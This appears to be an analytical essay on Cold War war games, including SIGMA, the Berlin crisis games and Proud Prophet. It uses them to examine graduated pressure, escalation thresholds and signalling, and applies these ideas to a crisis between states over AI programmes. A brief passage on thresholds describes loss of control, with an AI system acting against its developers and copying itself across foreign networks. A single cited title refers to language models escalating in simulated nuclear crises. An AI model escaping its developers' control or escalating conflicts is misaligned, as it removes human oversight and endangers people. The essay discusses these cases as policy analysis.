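Schneider and Ganz stress that the games kept reaching similar results even though scenarios, rules and players changed. This agreement is impressive, but the games were not independent tests, because one Pentagon agency ran the series, some officials played more than once, and Americans played Red. In II-64, Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, played the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, so whether Red yielded depended on what Rowen and his teammates thought Ho would do. If most American officials who knew the region already believed that Hanoi would hold out, each new game would reflect that same belief.

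Robert Johnson, a State Department official, led a 1964 study, which included a war game, of whether bombing would persuade Hanoi to stop. Kempster reports that Johnson's committee doubted from the start that it would. In the game, Hanoi "counterescalated" by sending more troops south, and play ended with the Americans still bombing while conditions in South Vietnam grew worse.

It is unclear which game this was. Kempster dates it to late summer, which fits II-64. But he also says Earle Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team as Army chief of staff, a post Wheeler held in April but had left by September. Other lists put Wheeler on the Blue team in both games. The outcome would fit either game, so Johnson's account does not count as a third result alongside I-64 and II-64.

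The record contains other conflicts:

- **Whether anyone played SIGMA I-63.** Some histories describe a game in spring 1963, and the diplomat William Sullivan remembered one that ended in an imaginary 1970 with 500,000 American troops stuck in Vietnam and riots against the draft. But a 1966 bulletin of the Joint War Games Agency reportedly lists I-63 as a cancelled game about Indonesia and Malaysia. The agency's own record is better evidence than a memoir, and Sullivan also played in 1962 and 1964, so he may have confused the games. The Hoover Institution counts ten SIGMA games, a total that the usual list reaches only by including I-63.
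- **Who ran SIGMA II-64.** One history credits RAND with designing and umpiring it. The Joint War Games Agency wrote the final report, and the Joint War Games Agency's *Quarterly Activities Bulletin No. 3* (1966) covers II-64 among the agency's games. The agency almost certainly ran it, perhaps with help from people at RAND.
- **When SIGMA II-65 took place.** The final report gives 26 to 30 July, while other accounts continue to 5 August. Memos in the CIA's *INTELLIGENCE WAR GAMES* (1965) support the earlier dates, since one written after a briefing on 21 July mentions that the agency was taking part "this week" in a game about Vietnam. The later date may be that of the senior officials' review.

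The figure of 500,000 troops needs similar caution. Some accounts attribute it to I-64, in which the communists supposedly won anyway. But that game had only two moves, and a SIGMA game usually covered two to four imagined months, which is very little time to send half a million soldiers.

Red's counter-moves are more useful evidence than its refusal to yield. Players did not have to judge Ho Chi Minh's resolve correctly to see that North Vietnam could shell airfields, put pressure on Thailand or send more men south. In *Air Power and Limited War*, Clodfelter found that the real bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, also did little to advance President Johnson's aims in South Vietnam, though he partly blamed the political limits Johnson placed on it.

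### Why many small steps may never be enough

An invented example shows how adaptation can defeat graduated pressure. Suppose a coercer demands that a target give up something worth 40 units to it. The first step causes 5 units of pain. The target then repairs, moves and replaces what it can, so each later step hurts 20 per cent less than the one before, even if the coercer is putting more effort into it. The steps cause 5, 4, 3.2 and 2.56 units of pain, and so on. The total of an endless series like this is the first term divided by one minus the ratio between terms:

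5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 25

| Steps taken | Pain from the latest step | Total so far | Pain still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 16.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 22.3 | 2.7 |

The total never passes 25, however long the coercer continues, so the target is better off enduring every step than giving up something worth 40.

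The last column shows a further problem, which is that the pain still to come falls with every step. Yielding can spare the target only that pain, so the target has the most reason to yield before the first blow and less after each one.

Gradual pressure can fail even if the target adapts more slowly. If each step hurts only 10 per cent less than the last, the total pain rises to 50 units, which is more than the 40 the target would have to give up, so a target that foresaw this would yield at once. But a target might wait to find out whether the coercer is serious. After three steps it would know that the threat was real, but it would no longer have a reason to give in, because only 36 units of pain would remain.

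The example keeps the value of the stake at 40 throughout. If bombing stiffens the target's will, as the organisers of SIGMA II-64 concluded, the target values the stake more as the bombing continues, while it has less pain left to face.

LeMay's approach would leave the target no time to adapt, so ten steps' worth of attacks would cause 50 units of pain instead of 22. This is an advantage if the target believes the threat beforehand. Once the attacks have happened, however, the coercer can no longer threaten that pain and needs another credible threat to get what it wants. A target that has already lost its factories may decide that it has little left to protect.

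A heavy blow could also start a larger war. Suppose the coercer values its aim at 40 units too, and the blow has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in the target's powerful ally, in which case the coercer would lose 500. The expected loss is 50, more than the aim is worth. The coercer may also have misjudged how much the target values the stake. If the target values it at 60 instead of 40, a threat to inflict a loss of 50 fails, and the coercer must either carry it out or back down in public.

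Small steps can still lead to a wider war. If each of ten steps carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of bringing in the ally, the combined chance is nearly one in ten. But the coercer can pause after any step to see how the ally is reacting. This is a sound argument for gradualism on grounds of the coercer's safety, but being able to pause does not make the target more likely to yield.

### Pressure on an AI programme

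A government that wants a rival to stop training its most advanced AI systems might first ban the sale of advanced chips to it, then persuade allies to stop selling it the machines that make them. It might next impose sanctions on the rival's AI companies and their banks, and finally sabotage the power supply of a data centre. Each measure is harsher than the last, and together they are meant to persuade the rival that continuing would be worse for it than stopping.

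The rival can adapt in ways that North Vietnam's planners would have recognised. It can disperse its computing over several sites so that no single failure stops the work, and harden those sites with spare transformers, backup cooling and closer checks on software and staff. It can also buy chips through third countries, make worse ones at home and use more of them, or develop training methods that need less computing. Dispersed sites can be slower and more expensive to run, and inferior chips use more electricity. But the rival has to make many of these changes only once, and they then weaken every later step in the pressure campaign.

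An AI programme may be easier to damage than the Viet Cong's supply system, at least at first. The insurgents could manage on 15 tons of supplies a day, whereas training a leading model takes a huge number of chips and a lot of power, usually in a few large buildings. But much of what the programme has achieved could survive the loss of those buildings, because copies of its trained models can be kept elsewhere and its researchers would still know what they have learned. A coercer that destroyed every large data centre might therefore be in Blue's position in II-64, with no targets left on its list and a rival still determined to go on.

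The rival's stake in its programme is probably harder to outweigh than the stake in the worked example. A government that expects advanced AI to decide its future security will put up with a great deal to keep its programme. Pressure could strengthen this belief, because the rival may reason that nobody would try so hard to stop something unimportant. It may also think controls on AI chips are meant to hold back its whole economy, much as analysts expected Hanoi to doubt that American aims were limited. If so, it would expect the pressure to continue even after it stopped training.

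The study group of 1964 doubted that Hanoi could call off the Viet Cong. Similarly, a government today could order a state laboratory to stop training a model, but might have less control over private companies or over researchers who already have copies. The coercer would also need to confirm that training had stopped. Otherwise it may keep up the pressure on a rival that has complied, which gives the rival less reason to comply. Demanding that the rival close a specific site and admit inspectors would avoid some of these problems, although the rival might find inspectors harder to accept than sanctions.

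Red's behaviour in II-64 suggests that a state under pressure may retaliate somewhere other than where it is being attacked. Red relied on its air defences to deal with the bombers and targeted the government in Saigon, the alliance with Thailand and the airfields. A rival under pressure over AI might cut off minerals that the coercer's chip industry needs, threaten the allies that enforced the controls, or attack the coercer's own data centres. Allies have reason to worry about this, as South Vietnam's leaders did. A coercer that counts only the damage to the rival's programme will underestimate the harm each step does to its own side.

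### If the aim is only delay

The planners of 1964 wanted Hanoi to change its policy, and destroying a factory was mainly a way to influence that decision. Sabotaging a training run, by contrast, directly delays the activity the coercer objects to. A government that wants only to stay ahead for a few more months therefore doesn't need its rival to yield, understand a message or even know who was responsible.

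Delay therefore escapes some of the conditions that graduated pressure has to meet, but not the one about adaptation. Suppose the first act of sabotage costs the rival a month, and each later act costs half as much as the one before because the rival has hardened its sites. The delays are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a month, and so on:

1 ÷ (1 − ½) = 2

The total delay stays under two months however many acts follow. The fourth act delays the rival by less than four days, yet it could provoke as much retaliation as the first. If the coercer needs three months to finish its own system or prepare its defences, such sabotage cannot delay the rival long enough. The result depends heavily on how fast the rival adapts. If each act delayed the rival by 80 per cent as long as the one before, the total could approach five months.

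Even two months may be an overestimate. That total counts each delay in full, but a power failure adds little if a chip shortage has already stopped the same training run. The attacks may also alarm the rival into adding money and staff. If that shortens a 24-month programme by a tenth, it saves 2.4 months, which is more than the two months lost, and the programme finishes earlier than it would have without the sabotage.

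Whether a short delay is worth these risks is part of the wider question of preventive action, meaning force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. An AI crisis exercise could at least make players estimate how much time sabotage would gain. If they favour it, as many did in RAND's sessions on a Chinese AI system, organisers could ask them to write down how many months they expect the first act to gain, let a Red team adapt and retaliate, and then ask for the same estimate for the second and third acts.

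## Thresholds: why players stopped short of nuclear use, and whether AI offers a similar line

In SIGMA I-64, Blue used only conventional bombs against North Vietnam, even though the bombing achieved little and North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons of its own. Players in most Cold War crisis games also stopped short of nuclear use. Strategists explained this restraint with the idea of a threshold, a line between kinds of action that both sides recognise and that is hard to cross unnoticed. Rivals in an AI crisis would need a similar line to stop at, but most of the obvious candidates are poor.

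### How a line holds without an agreement

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) asked people to name heads or tails, knowing they would win only if they matched a partner they could not consult. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. Neither side of a coin is better, but people usually say "heads" first, so each person expected their partner to choose it and to expect the same of them. Two of these 42 people picked at random would have matched about three times in four, compared with about half the time if both answers had been equally popular.

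Schelling thought enemies limit their wars in much the same way. They rarely negotiate while they fight, so each side has to find a limit it can expect the other to recognize. A limit is easier to find if what lies beyond it is different in kind, as with a river or a border. One of his examples was poison gas, which the armies in Europe did not use against each other in the Second World War. Everyone understands "no gas", but "some gas" leaves both sides guessing how much, where and in what circumstances.

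A limit of "none" is also less vulnerable than "some" to errors in counting. If two armies accept a limit of 100 shells a day, and each can misjudge the other's fire by 20 per cent, an army that fires 95 shells may appear to have fired 114, and the enemy may retaliate for a violation that never happened. With a limit of zero, the same percentage error makes no difference, because an army that fires no shells is still counted as firing none.

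This is why using even a very small nuclear weapon matters beyond the damage it does. A heavy conventional raid might destroy as much, but once one side has used a nuclear weapon, neither knows where the other expects to stop next. Schelling's argument explains where enemies stop, but not why they want to stop.

### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist who had advised the players in the social scientists' 1956 game, arranged a series of such lines on an "escalation ladder", in which each rung is a level of conflict. *Concepts and Models of Escalation* (Davis and Stan, 1984) reprints a 16-rung version from 1962 and a 44-rung version from 1965. The longer ladder starts with an "ostensible crisis" and ends with "spasm or insensate war", and six thresholds divide its rungs into seven groups.

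| Kahn's threshold | Just below it | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't rock the boat | Solemn declarations | Hardening of positions, shows of force |
| Nuclear war is unthinkable | Dramatic military confrontations | A provocative break in diplomatic relations, then large conventional war |
| No nuclear use | A worldwide embargo or blockade | Local nuclear war |
| Central sanctuary | Evacuation of about 70 per cent of the population | Limited attacks on a superpower's homeland |
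| Central war | Reprisals by both sides | A formal declaration of general war |
| City targeting | Attacks on the enemy's forces | Attacks on cities |

Kahn thought some nuclear explosions would not cross the nuclear threshold. He placed that threshold between rungs 20 and 21 but put "barely nuclear war" at rung 15, which covered cases such as an explosion that was accidental or could pass for an accident. Whether someone has crossed a line therefore depends partly on how the other side interprets the event.

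He also admitted that he had assumed the Soviets would follow a pattern of military behaviour that might suit only American analysts. Davis and Stan, who were preparing rules for a computer model of superpower war, thought this a serious problem. Users of the ladder would imagine a war that climbed one rung at a time and could stop at any rung, whereas Soviet military writers favoured decisive action and keeping the initiative. The Soviets also did not appear to regard using chemical weapons as escalation in the way they regarded using nuclear ones, so NATO could have thought a chemical attack crossed a line that Moscow did not recognise.

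Davis and Stan found more common ground between the two sides on nuclear weapons. They judged that the Soviets were more inclined to recognise thresholds than Western analysts usually assumed, mainly because the military balance had moved in Moscow's favour. They also expected Moscow to keep urging Western Europe to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons. A state that expects to do well in a conventional war has good reason to want such a rule. Rivals can thus recognise the same threshold even when it helps one of them more, and each will promote the thresholds that suit its own strengths.

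### How often players used nuclear weapons

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds of the RAND social scientists' game. W. Phillips Davison of RAND wrote that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the governments they had criticised. In the mathematicians' game, players started nuclear wars several times.

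Emery argues in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* that realism explains the difference, because players who had to think like a particular government felt the human consequences of their decisions, while players who moved quantities around a board did not. But the two games differed in almost every respect, and the mathematicians' rules rewarded whoever struck first. In one part of their table of bomb effects, the first attacker destroyed half of its target's capital, but a victim that struck back in the same year destroyed only 30 per cent of the attacker's. Players could notice this advantage without being callous. In the social scientists' fourth round, the players discussed the huge casualties of an atomic war in Europe, but the mild Soviet policy gave them little reason to start one.

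The Berlin games brought officials closer to fighting. The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) is a catalogue entry for a game held from 8 to 11 September, with four moves and two teams of about four players from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House. A second game followed at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October. In August Nitze (1961), a senior Pentagon official, had circulated a list of proposed participants, apparently for the first game. It included McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow, Henry Kissinger and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, and listed Schelling among the organisers and observers. The list had far more names than the two teams needed, so some of these people may not have played.

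A participant in the crisis games of the early 1960s described them in an interview for the Boston public broadcaster WGBH. The scenario usually began with something like an uprising in East Germany. Soviet troops then moved in and took over Berlin, leaving Blue, the Western team, to rescue or reinforce Western garrisons of about 12,000 soldiers. Blue might send a column down the motorway with orders to keep moving, clear any obstacles and fire if fired upon. Each side tried to force the other to make the next dangerous move.

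The organisers of the first such game he joined expected nuclear war to develop so quickly that they planned to study decisions at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers. Hardly anything happened there, in that game or the many that followed, because players rarely came close to using nuclear weapons.

He thought this was partly because players regarded nuclear weapons as different from all others. They also believed that American and Soviet soldiers must never shoot at each other, so Red preferred to confront the Americans with East German troops. And the officials were cautious people who assumed the Soviets were cautious too. The rule about soldiers complicates the evidence, because players who stopped before the first shot between the superpowers never tested the nuclear threshold. Red's use of East Germans also shows that a player can respect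 a line and keep up the pressure through a proxy.

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) has the largest sample, 26 American games held between 1958 and 1972. The players were diplomats, military officers and civilian strategists, and they used nuclear weapons in two of the games. Emery reports that they did so when American troops faced serious defeat, and that they regretted it afterwards. He describes all 26 as MIT games, but the sample also includes the Pentagon's SIGMA I-64.

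Pauly searched the records for the reasons players gave for not using nuclear weapons. In a review of Pauly's study, *Article Review 120*, Ludvik (2019) lists how many games each reason appeared in. Players in a single game could give several reasons.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| No military need for them | 9 |
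| Harm to reputation, at home or abroad | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 (2 elsewhere in Ludvik's review) |
| Harm to the tradition of non-use | 1 |

Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games, or about 8 per cent. Even if the games had been independent, a sample this small would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 25 per cent. Some of the games may also have given players no serious reason to consider nuclear weapons. Ludvik makes this point about POLEX I, a game about a crisis in Poland. NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops entered Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so players' restraint in a fictional Polish crisis may need no special explanation. If half the games were like this, the rate among the rest would be two in 13, or about 15 per cent. The sample also ends in 1972, eleven years before Proud Prophet, a game in which the war became nuclear.

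### What held them back

In the games described to WGBH, Control fed the teams false information about each other to provoke more aggressive moves, though it could have used its scenarios and rulings to steer players away from nuclear war. The provocation rarely worked. The organisers of another game, DETEX, made small nuclear weapons as attractive and low-risk as they could, but the American players still did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

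Control may have influenced players more subtly through the political setting. *Politically unthinkable*, a paper on American debates about a Soviet first strike, calls for nuclear scenarios that account for political factors seen in real crises. Free-form games already include many of these factors, because Control can have an ally object or Congress refuse support. This makes the games more realistic than a purely technical scenario, but the players' restraint then depends partly on how alarmed Control makes the allies.

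Fear of retaliation was the most common reason players gave for not using nuclear weapons, and in five games it was the only one. But players also held back against opponents without nuclear weapons, and in SIGMA I-64 the only reason they gave was that such weapons had no military use. These counts are rough, since Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. Pauly classified the players' reasoning in EPSILON 72 as fear of retaliation. The players had said that nobody could promise the conflict would not escalate, but also that they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in such limited fighting.

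Moral aversion is harder to assess because players rarely mentioned it. Ludvik takes their silence as evidence that few policymakers felt a strong moral taboo. Emery argues that moral objections sounded irrational in strategists' professional language, so players acted on them without voicing them. He may be right, but the records don't show whether players were held back by unspoken moral objections or by ordinary fear. Emery accepts that self-interest is at least as plausible a motive. He prefers the moral explanation mainly because of the contrast with the mathematicians' game, but that game's rules could explain much of the contrast.

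Concern for reputation fits Schelling's theory best. A president who uses a nuclear weapon loses standing because allies and voters already think of such weapons as different. A player can worry about this without sharing their view, as long as the player expects them to hold it. Most likely, fear of retaliation and the lack of any military need gave players most of their reasons to stop, while a shared belief that nuclear weapons were special determined the point at which they stopped.

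The result also depended on who played. Pauly found senior players much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates in similar games of the 1960s. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses the alarming headlines about language models in simulated nuclear crises.

### Candidate lines in an AI crisis

The nuclear threshold worked in the games because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, a weapon is either nuclear or it isn't, and both sides saw nuclear weapons as different from other weapons. A threshold in an AI crisis would have to be visible, discrete and understood the same way by both sides.

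| Candidate line | Visible? | Discrete? | Understood alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical strike on a data centre | Yes | Mostly | Probably, if it is on the rival's own territory |
| Sabotage of a data centre by software | Often not | No, it ranges from slower work to burnt-out equipment | Doubtful |
| Theft of a model | Rarely at the time | Only partly | Doubtful |
| Declared capability level | The declaration is, the capability is not | Only on paper | No |
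| Loss of control of an AI system | Often late | No | Unclear |

The judgements in the last column are guesses, but organisers could test them with a version of Schelling's coin question. They would give Blue and Red the same list of acts, keep the teams apart, and ask each to mark the mildest act that the other would treat as an attack. If many pairs of teams marked the same act, that act would be a promising place for a line.

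Theft of a model is a poor threshold mainly because the victim may not notice it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may discover the theft months later or never. Theft also comes in degrees. A spy might take the trained model itself, only the code that produced it, or a few pages on how to train a better one. A rival could also put millions of questions to the model through its public service and train an imitation on the answers, which some people would call theft and others use. Governments have also long expected spying and punished it quietly. The thief would probably count on that custom, while the victim might think it no longer applied to a model that had cost billions and that a rival could be using within days.

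Loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, has a different weakness as a threshold. It cannot restrain anyone directly, because nobody decides to lose control of a system the way a government decides to fire a missile. It is also hard to say when control has been lost, because many cases fall between a program that ignores one instruction, which is a fault, and one that copies itself across foreign networks, which is an emergency. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise learned only after a week of game time that they were facing such an emergency.

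A government whose networks came under attack from a rival's runaway system would have to decide whether to believe the attack was an accident, as in Kahn's "barely nuclear war". Two governments could prepare for this by agreeing to warn each other as soon as a system starts running on computers its developer does not control, which is a more definite event than "loss of control". The agreement would serve as an alarm, but either government could stay silent out of embarrassment.

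### Why capability makes a poor line

A capability line would run between AI systems that a rival can tolerate and systems that it cannot. The trouble is that capability has been rising without an obvious break. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives these results:

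| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |

On these figures, the horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Progress got faster, but a change of pace is clear only in hindsight and doesn't separate one kind of system from another.

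Two governments looking for a natural limit might settle on eight hours, a full working day. At a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon grows from six hours to eight in about 37 days, and nothing in particular happens to a model as it passes the mark. Errors in measurement then cause the same trouble as in the example of the shells. METR (March 2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, describes a correction that lowered the results of recent models by up to 20 per cent. At the same pace, a reduction of that size is worth about a month of progress:

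89 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 29 days

A government that had planned to act at eight hours could thus have acted a month early because of a statistical choice. The same model would also have a shorter horizon if METR required it to succeed 80 per cent of the time, so a government that wanted more time before acting could insist on that stricter test. METR (May 2026) reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so governments could not reliably tell when a model had crossed a line set above that point.

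Some AI companies have drawn their own lines. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, and *Path to Astra* (September 2026) declared that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. The declaration was public and dated, which made it easier to recognise than a point on METR's curve, but OpenAI chose the date. On 7 August it had said that it could not rule out the Critical level. It made the declaration on 1 September and two days later began releasing the model to selected customers, with limits on its most powerful cyber functions. A foreign government could have taken any of these dates as the moment the model crossed the line, or concluded that it had crossed earlier, inside the company.

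OpenAI uses its levels to decide which safeguards a model needs, so Critical was not meant to mark the point where a rival state would act. Other developers do not have to adopt OpenAI's definition of Critical, and OpenAI can change it. If a government treated Critical as a threshold for action, companies would also have a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached it, at least in countries that expected to suffer as a result.

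Officials tried something similar in one of the games described to WGBH. American, British, French and German players tested a procedure that divided a crisis into stages, with decisions agreed in advance for each. After about two and a half days, they agreed that it had mainly replaced arguments about what to do next with arguments about which stage they were in. Players who opposed an action could deny that its stage had arrived. Governments that tied sanctions or sabotage to an AI capability level would probably have the same arguments, with less evidence, because their rival would not have let them test the model.

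A capability could become a recognised line if a public event revealed it, as President Truman's announcement of the first Soviet nuclear test did in 1949. A government might demonstrate an AI system by having it disable a power grid built for the purpose. But the system would already exist by then, so a rival could no longer ask that government to stop short of the capability.

### Physical attack as the remaining line

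The absence of a good AI threshold may matter less than it seems, because older thresholds would still apply in an AI crisis between great powers. A missile strike on a data centre does damage that satellites can photograph, and it may kill people. Neither government needs to understand AI to know what has happened. If the data centre is on the rival's own territory, the strike also crosses Kahn's central sanctuary threshold, which separates attacks on a homeland from lesser conflicts. The Berlin players' rule that American and Soviet soldiers must not shoot at each other suggests that officials can hold to a line far below nuclear use.

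"No physical attack" is probably the best line available. It has the advantage Schelling described of forbidding an act entirely rather than allowing some of it. But it still permits much that a nation might fear. A government could cut off its rival's chips, steal its models and corrupt its training runs without a physical attack, much as Red could press the Americans in Berlin without using Soviet troops.

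The line is also unclear in some cases. Companies build data centres in other countries, and a strike on one of those would not touch the rival's homeland. Software can make a transformer overheat until it burns, causing the same damage as a small bomb without an explosion that a satellite could photograph. The victim would call that a physical attack, but the attacker could reply that it had only sent code.

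## Signals: what Proud Prophet showed about misreading, and what could count as a signal in an AI crisis

A limit on a war can hold only if each side believes the other intends to keep to it. Governments try to create that belief with signals, which are acts or messages meant to change what the other side believes about their intentions. In Proud Prophet, the Pentagon's 1983 game of a war with the Soviet Union, Blue fired a few very small nuclear shells, explained over a hotline that it wanted to keep the war limited, and finally ordered a general nuclear attack. Players in most earlier games had avoided using nuclear weapons, so Proud Prophet is one of the few games that can show whether signals still work after the first nuclear strike.

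### A game with two secret players

Frank Jones reconstructs the game in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College. Schelling proposed it in November 1981 to Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's secretary of defense, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, had opposed an earlier proposal by Schelling for a superpower crisis exercise. The new game would test existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis, and Weinberger and the chairman would make the decisions themselves.

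Weinberger agreed, but he wanted his involvement kept secret because he expected players to behave differently if they knew, and he worried that a leak would alarm Moscow. That worry was reasonable in 1983, although the National Security Archive has documented a debate over whether the Soviets really feared a Western nuclear attack. Phillip Karber, who ran a new strategy centre at the National Defense University, stood in for Weinberger. Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, stood in for General John Vessey, who had since become chairman. Each morning Karber went to the Pentagon or telephoned to discuss the situation with Weinberger and Vessey. This let Weinberger take part without the players watching him, but he learned what Red was doing largely through Karber.

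The organisers spent a year and a half writing scenarios and rules, holding a trial run and playing a separate game about mobilising industry. More than 200 people took part. The Red team, made up of Defense Department staff, intelligence analysts and others, followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The Blue team followed a 1967 NATO doctrine with three stages: direct defence, deliberate escalation (which could include limited nuclear strikes) and a general nuclear response. Schelling directed the Control team.

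The main phase began on 13 June and ran around the clock for 12 days. Jones describes these days as spread over seven weeks, which makes sense if the count starts with a one-day session on 2 May.

### From Bonn to general nuclear war

Red mobilised under cover of a training exercise and secretly released a biological agent in Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. When Red's armies attacked, NATO held in the centre and south but fell back in the north, and Red used chemical weapons on air bases to keep NATO's aircraft away from Red's tanks. On the fifth day, with the northern line close to collapse, Weinberger authorised the use of 11 nuclear artillery shells, each less powerful than 1,000 tons of TNT.

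American planners had assumed that the Soviets would stop after a small strike of this kind and accept a ceasefire. Red paused its advance, but it also fired its own nuclear weapons to keep reinforcements from reaching the front. The front stabilised, and for a few days both sides kept their nuclear strikes close to it. Then they extended the strikes along the front and began to hit ports, bridges and airfields far behind it. Each side explained its actions over the hotline, but neither trusted the other.

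Both sides then turned to larger strategic weapons. They aimed at military targets, including the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk, but still destroyed cities, including London and Paris. Strikes also hit Hawaii, Alaska and American allies in Asia. Weinberger then ordered the last stage of NATO's doctrine. Paul Bracken, a strategist and the game's official chronicler, puts the death toll at half a billion.

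Both teams went on sparing the centre of each other's homeland after crossing the nuclear threshold. According to War Room, the continental United States and the European Soviet Union were still untouched when Weinberger gave that order. Baltiysk is on Soviet territory in Europe, so Jones presumably means the Soviet heartland. For several days, then, the teams hit only the edges of each other's homeland, much as Kahn's central sanctuary threshold would suggest. They may have been observing a tacit limit that needed no explanation over the hotline, or they may have had more urgent targets in Europe.

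### What the evidence can support

Censors removed much of the after-action report, and the remaining text describes its conclusions as tentative. Most of the story comes from three later accounts: Bracken's book *The Second Nuclear Age*, a 2022 interview with Karber, and a *New York Times* article by William Langewiesche.

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The game's aims, the organisations involved and Red's strategic plan | Declassified part of the report | Strong |
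| The organisers' findings and what they meant for real policy | Redacted | No public evidence |
| Signals that seem clear to the sender are hard for the other side to understand | Jones's quotation from the report | Fair, but he gives no example from play |
| Weinberger and Vessey took part through stand-ins | Karber and Bracken | Good, since both worked on the game |
| The order of attacks and the distrust of the hotline | Karber and Langewiesche | Moderate |
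| Half a billion dead | Bracken | A rough estimate within the game |
| Weinberger and Vessey rejected several strategies afterwards | Bracken | Limited, since it rests on one observer |

The most quoted line from Proud Prophet is about signals. In Jones's version, signals that one side thinks are "simple and clear" are hard for the other to understand, "even in a game". The claim is plausible, but the findings are redacted, so readers cannot tell which signals the organisers had in mind or how often teams misread them.

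The recollections also disagree about how Red answered Blue's limited nuclear use. Karber describes massive retaliation, but in the reported sequence Red first replied in kind, and the war took days to spread. If Red retaliated massively at once, Blue's signal failed completely. If Red matched Blue's first strikes, it may have understood that Blue wanted a limited nuclear war and been willing to fight one, but not willing to stop.

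Karber concluded that the American players' ideas about the Soviets "did not fit reality". But Americans also played Red, so the game showed only that American experts on Soviet war plans did not expect Moscow to react as NATO's planners had assumed. This still mattered because Blue's plan depended on that assumption.

The game's effect on American strategy is uncertain. According to Bracken, Weinberger and Vessey decided that many current ideas were irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do. They discarded the early use of nuclear weapons and "launch on warning", which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Bracken also says Weinberger learned that the government was "woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis". Some accounts add that Washington then turned to conventional forces and to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile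 shield. But Reagan had announced that plan in March 1983, before the game began, and NATO formally kept its three-stage doctrine until the end of the Cold War. The game probably changed how Weinberger and Vessey saw their options more than it changed NATO's plans.

### How a signal fails

Economists study signals as a game between a sender who knows something and a receiver who does not. In this case Blue knows whether it wants a limited war, and Red has to guess. Suppose that before the first shell, Red thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Blue wants to keep the war limited and a 70 per cent chance that Blue intends to expand it. A Blue that wanted a limited war would certainly start with a few small shells. A Blue with larger plans might do so half the time, because small shells are a sensible way to stop tanks close to its own troops. After the shells land, the chance that Blue wants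 a limited war is:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

Red has learned something, but it still thinks Blue will probably expand the war. Red could be 90 per cent sure of Blue's restraint only if a Blue that planned to expand the war would open this way less than one time in twenty.

An assurance over the hotline would leave Red's estimate at 46 per cent, because both kinds of Blue want Red to hold back and both would send it. In *Signaling Games* (2007), the economist Joel Sobel calls this a pooling equilibrium, in which every type of sender sends the same signal and the receiver cannot tell them apart. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals. A liar can promise good intentions as easily as an honest sender can, but a hotline can also carry facts that the other side can check, such as a ship's position.

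Red had a further reason for mistrust. Its strategic plan, which survives in the declassified part of the report, included using peace talks and truces to regroup, deceive the enemy and take whatever advantage the enemy allowed. A team that intends to use a truce this way will expect its opponent to do the same. The organisers wrote that suspicion into Red's role because they believed the Soviets held it, so the failure of the hotline was partly built into the game.

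Blue also had to use its shells to send two messages that were hard to combine. It had to threaten worse to make Red stop, while promising that worse would not follow if Red did stop, so that Red would not strike first on a larger scale. An opponent that knew NATO's doctrine could see the shells as the second of three stages and start preparing for the third. If it also thought that the side with the initiative wins, as Davis and Stan believed Soviet military writers did, a small strike gave it a reason to act quickly.

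Meanwhile the fighting continued. Suppose a team needs six hours to write a message, send it and have the other side debate it, while commanders launch a new strike every two hours. Three more strikes will land before the reply is ready, and the receiver will judge the message by them. The war plans in Proud Prophet gave both teams a next step for each day, but stopping required a new decision. To be believed, Blue might have had to stop firing for a day and accept the loss of ground that it had used the shells to avoid.

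The players could therefore have mistrusted each other without any misunderstanding. Even if Red had known Blue's intentions perfectly, it could have preferred to keep fighting for what it had invaded to get. Better signals would have helped only if Red had also wanted to stop on terms Blue could accept.

### OpenAI's pause as seen from outside

In an AI crisis, a government might try to show restraint by halting the training of its country's most advanced models. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 gives some idea of how a rival might interpret that. Chinese officials could draw conclusions from the pause even though OpenAI gave safety as its reason, which means it was not strictly a signal to Beijing.

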